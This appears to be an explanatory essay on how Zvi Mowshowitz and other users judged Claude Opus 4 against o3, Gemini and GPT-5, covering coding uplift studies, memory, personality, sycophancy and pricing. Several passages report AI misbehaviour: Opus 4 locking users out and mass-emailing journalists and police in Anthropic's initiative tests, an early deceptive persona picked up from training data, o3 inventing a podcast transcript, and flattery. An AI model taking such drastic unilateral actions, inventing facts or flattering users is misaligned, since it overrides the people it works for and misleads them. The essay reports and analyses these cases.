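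Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The raw results suggest a speedup: tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both intervals include zero. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

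Self-reports have meanwhile become more positive. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR has since run a trial in which nobody had to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two models to use on the same problem. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. A similar trial of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in May 2025 would have answered the question that most of Mowshowitz's programmers were trying to answer from their own impressions.

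Mowshowitz returned to coding in January 2026 and described his experience with Claude Code in a series of posts called "Claude Codes". Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 by then, so he never reviewed Opus 4 as a coding agent from his own use while it was new.

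## What were the models like in everyday use, and when did he prefer a rival?

Mowshowitz had to rely on programmers to judge Claude's coding, but he could judge its answers to ordinary questions from his own use. A week after the release, he wrote in *AI #118* that he was "once again defaulting to Claude" for most of his language model use, though he would often check o3 too, and perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro.

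### Which model to ask

In early June he added that hard or important questions can justify looking beyond Claude, and that anyone facing one should put it to Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, then compare and combine the answers. So he rarely had to decide which rival was better. For everything else, his rule of thumb for the average paying customer was still Opus, or o3 for someone who subscribed to ChatGPT instead. This suggests he didn't think the gap was big enough to make everyone switch companies.

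Asking three models takes a few extra minutes and can catch a mistake that only one of them makes. It helps less with mistakes they share, such as the 8.8 − 8.11 error.

Mowshowitz still liked o3 for jobs that mostly needed competent tool use, such as web search. He had already written in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* that o3 "shines" at stringing tools together and persisting. Its drawback was hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact. He repeatedly called o3 a "lying liar", and Hasan Can, a user he quotes, called it a "crap" model next to Claude 4 and Gemini because it hallucinated.

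Mowshowitz didn't go that far, because he thought a user could predict when o3 would make things up. It rarely did so when it could find the true answer, so it was safest to give it problems it could definitely solve. In *AI #120* he passed on a story of the opposite case, in which ChatGPT told a user it had the transcript of a podcast episode it couldn't have seen, then invented the whole episode when the user asked for it. His rule is hard to apply because people often don't know in advance whether a question has an answer the model can find.

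For such cases he suggested pasting the reply into a new window, preferably with a different model, and asking it to check every claim. He noted that an AI company could build in this check, but that most people wouldn't accept double the cost and waiting time. He also thought Opus could now do much of the work for which people had tolerated o3's made-up claims, such as answering questions about legislation.

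The choice also depended on what a user wanted from an answer. Gallabytes compared Claude, o3 and Gemini as if they were doctors, and found Claude weaker on the literature but much better at ruling out hypotheses and leaving out irrelevant material. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic cared about this, while its rivals trained toward metrics that gave it less weight.

### Memory and the $200 question

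Memory gave many people a simpler reason to stay with o3, since ChatGPT could remember a user between conversations and Claude couldn't. Nathan Lands liked Claude 4's responses best but had already gone back to o3 because memory made it so much more useful. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, thought Anthropic would hurt itself if it left the feature to other companies.

Mowshowitz replied that Claude was better by enough to make up for the missing memory. He added that the feature could draw on old chats once it arrived, so nobody had to worry about the long term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hinted in January that memory was coming, and Mowshowitz wanted the company to make it a priority. Anthropic later added it. His point about old chats is a good answer to someone who fears losing months of history by choosing Claude, but it didn't help Lands, who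 wanted memory right away.

Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes AI software, agreed with Lands in its launch-day review, *Vibe Check*. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, kept o3 for day-to-day tasks, largely because of memory, and said Opus would have to be a lot smarter and faster to make him give that up. But he chose Opus for coding. For the company's email assistant, it built an endlessly scrolling list that was close to finished, but not good enough to ship.

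Shipper considered o3 a significantly better writer than Opus, but he thought Opus was a great editor. He and a colleague gave it principles for good writing and a mix of interesting and boring pieces, and it correctly identified the boring ones and explained why they were boring. It also read 50,000 words of his unfinished book and found themes he had sensed but never articulated. He treated Opus as a powerful backup for long research jobs. It could run several search agents in parallel, and it gathered 645 sources when he asked it to predict his career.

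The two reviewers agreed about much of what Opus did well but chose different defaults. Shipper based his choice more on the product around the model than on the quality of its answers. He was also less eager than he had been six months earlier to move all his work to each new model.

Mowshowitz was paying for Claude's expensive Max plan and the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, but he wasn't sure he was getting much from the ChatGPT one. Even before Opus 4, he doubted that he often reached the $20 plan's limits on o3, and he never reached its limits on anything else. He kept the $200 plan for early access to new features and because he had hopes for the o3-powered version of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and for the upcoming o3-pro. Claude Max seemed to him "like a better bet", though he put a question mark after it. It was likewise a good buy for people who would otherwise run out of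 Opus, but most casual users were unlikely to use that much.

### Did Opus 4 keep the character of Opus 3?

Some users cared more about what Claude was like to talk to than about its memory. They were fond of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, because it was playful, a little strange and willing to follow a conversation wherever it led. Mowshowitz thought Opus 4 had the core of that character but behaved like a standard AI assistant unless the user gave it room to do otherwise.

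JM Bollenbacher gave the fullest account. Bollenbacher thought Opus 4 had the old model's depth but planned and recapped a lot, was less at ease in the moment and wasn't "quite as lovably whacky", and blamed the public training data for giving the model an idea of how an AI should behave. The system card provides some support for this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that early versions of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic experiment, probably because about 150,000 transcripts from that research were in the training data. A model can evidently pick up a manner from texts about AI, though this doesn't prove that Opus 4 got its assistant manner that way.

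The other evidence is mostly first impressions. Jes Wolfe felt that "old Claude is back", and Mark Schroder found Opus opinionated in a nice way. Bollenbacher called the assessment preliminary, as it was based on a few hours and a few hundred messages. These people also already loved Opus 3 and were hoping to find it again. David Dabney compared it to returning to a favorite old video game and being stunned that it doesn't hold up, which suggests that nostalgia led some users to remember Opus 3 as better than it was. Mowshowitz pointed out a bias in the other direction, since users had had a long time to learn how to draw out Opus 3 and only a few days with Opus 4.

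He also quotes a user called Yeshua God, who wrote that earlier models "performed" intelligence but Opus 4 "experiences" it. Other people could check some of the behavior reported in the review, such as the model staying coherent through ten-hour sessions and finding hidden assumptions in its own earlier statements, but the claim about experience doesn't follow from that behavior. A model trained on human writing can fluently describe an inner life whether or not it has one, and Anthropic wasn't confident that Claude's reports about itself gave meaningful insight into its moral status. Mowshowitz didn't endorse the user's claim and expected many more posts like it.

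### Confident answers from memory

Nikita Sokolsky complained that Opus 4 was sometimes "lazy". On one question, it answered from its training data and left out one of the figures, while Sonnet 3.7 searched the web and got everything right. Sokolsky rated Claude 4 about 10% better than 3.7 when it searched, but worse when it didn't. A user could tell the model to search, but would first have to realize that the question needed it.

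Users also disagreed about whether the Claude 4 models could tell that they had taken over a conversation from another model. The new model receives the earlier exchange as text, and style may be its only clue that another model wrote some of it. Schroder switched both Claude 4 models into a long-running personal chat and reported that each could identify exactly where it had taken over. One described the earlier replies as more "confrontational" than its own. But PhilMarHal reported that Sonnet 4 treated an ongoing Sonnet 3.7 chat as entirely its own work and argued that it would have noticed a clear switch.

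Schroder's question may have hinted to the models that there was a switch to find, which would explain some of the difference. PhilMarHal thought the common thread was that Claude 4 was very confident in whatever it believed, and that this fitted other reports of extra hallucinations. Two anecdotes can't establish that, but they show why it was unwise to trust the model's answers about its own history.

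### Was it a flatterer?

Sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them against the facts, was a sensitive subject that spring because a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had been extremely fawning. Peter Stillman, a casual user who only wanted to add up calories and protein, found the new Claude "insufferable" because it kept trying to convince him he was brilliant, so he went back to the smaller Haiku 3.5. Mowshowitz replied on 26 May that he hadn't noticed a big problem and liked the personality, but that a small model was a reasonable choice for that task.

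Less than two weeks later, he wrote that his system prompt for Opus, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, was "almost entirely about anti-sycophancy" because he was pretty happy otherwise. This is compatible with his first remark, since flattery could be a modest problem and still be the main thing he wanted to change. But if he was already using some version of that prompt in May, he wasn't seeing the model that most customers saw, and his first remark is weak evidence of how much it flattered them.

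Anthropic found "no serious sycophancy" in its own tests. Opus 4 was in line with earlier Claude models and generally didn't endorse false claims, although it was somewhat more likely than Sonnet 3.7 to "enthusiastically reinforce the user's values". Stillman's complaint was about excessive praise, which a model can give while still passing a test for false agreement, so his experience doesn't contradict the main finding. Mowshowitz wanted future tests to cover a wider range of questions.

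The model was also fairly easy to lead into agreement. Robert Long, who studies the possible welfare of AI systems, found that suggesting Claude was censoring itself would get it to "admit" that Ringo was the best Beatle. In Every's editing test, however, Shipper found Opus 4 willing to call a boring piece boring, whereas he complained that earlier versions of Claude would give a piece a B+ and raise the grade after any edit. But he had given Opus 4 standards to apply, unlike a user who simply asks "Is this good?"

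Instructions like the ones Mowshowitz used could make the model too harsh. In his August post *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, he quotes a user, Koos, whose whole system prompt told the model to criticize everything and avoid sycophancy. Koos found that Opus 4 was then "just cruel" and constantly made petty remarks. Another user, armistice, found Opus 4 extremely subservient.

### How much initiative is too much?

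Mowshowitz thought that users who wanted a capable agent had to accept some unpredictability. He wrote that a model with little initiative is mostly harmless but useless for many purposes, while one that is eager to get things done will sometimes do things its user didn't intend. He guessed that Opus 4 started at about 8 out of 10 for initiative and that the system prompt could raise or lower it.

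Mowshowitz warned against encouraging Opus 4 to take as much initiative as possible. Anthropic had put the model in test scenarios where its users were committing flagrant wrongdoing, given it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative". It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said this couldn't happen in normal use. The company still advised caution, because an agent with incomplete or misleading information could accuse an innocent person. Mowshowitz didn't want current models to contact the press or authorities unprompted, but he doubted that anyone knew how to remove the behavior without making the model less useful. Switching to OpenAI's o4-mini or xAI's Grok 3 mini wouldn't avoid the problem, since a developer called Theo quickly got both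 to do the same thing.

Anthropic seems to have made the models more persistent while reducing their tendency to go beyond the request, so users didn't have to choose entirely between persistence and restraint. According to Every, Opus 4 could code for long periods on its own without trying to "build the Taj Mahal" when someone asked it to change the color of a button, as Sonnet 3.7 had. Yoav Tzfati thought Sonnet 4 was now slightly under-eager.

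Shipper later had several models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and reported that Opus 4 couldn't lie and that o3 dominated. Mowshowitz suspected that better prompting would have made Claude more devious. He decided that in most cases he would want an AI with "no game" as his agent.

### How long did the preference last?

OpenAI responded within three weeks by cutting o3's price for developers by 80% on 10 June, from $10 to $2 per million tokens read and from $40 to $8 per million written, as Willison noted. Opus 4 had cost 1.5 times as much as o3 per token read, and now cost 7.5 times as much. Subscribers on ChatGPT's $20 plan also got twice as much use of o3.

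o3-pro, which uses far more computing on each question, came out the same day. Mowshowitz had kept his $200 subscription partly for it, and in *o3 turns pro* he reported that its answers were definitely better than o3's. But they took fifteen minutes or more, long enough to break his concentration. He thought o3-pro hallucinated only modestly less and that anyone who preferred Opus to o3 would probably still want Opus, perhaps alongside o3-pro. For many purposes, he considered the price cut more important. He wrote that most people didn't need o3-pro and that if they were going to pay for an expensive subscription, it should be Claude Max.

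Anthropic replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 on 5 August, at the same price. Mowshowitz called it an incremental update that probably helped coding agents more than the scores indicated. He expected little change elsewhere except less sycophancy, which he put down partly to a new system prompt in the Claude app. Koos and armistice found the new model better at pushing back.

GPT-5 followed two days later and ended Claude's run as his general default. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called the thinking version a substantial upgrade over o3, above all because it hallucinated less. He still preferred Opus when it could think enough for the job, but he believed OpenAI was getting more out of extra time and computing. He now chose a model by how long he was prepared to wait:

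| Time available | First choice | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| None, for trivial questions or chat | GPT-5, Sonnet 4 or Gemini Flash, by taste | |
| Short of a minute or so | Opus 4.1 | |
| A few minutes | GPT-5-Thinking | Opus 4.1, then Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Long enough to go and do something else | GPT-5-Pro | Opus in Research mode |

Claude also had quality problems in late summer 2025. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) recorded that faults in the software serving the models affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Another bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with greater effects in the final week. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marked the problems as resolved on 17 September. In a postmortem that Willison quoted, the company blamed three infrastructure bugs and denied ever reducing quality because of demand. Some complaints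 about Claude in those weeks may therefore have been caused by these bugs rather than by changes to the models themselves.

Mowshowitz later came to prefer Claude again overall. He titled his review of a successor *Claude Opus 4.5 Is The Best Model Available*, although he thought people who wanted only the facts or a cold technical explanation might be better off with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.
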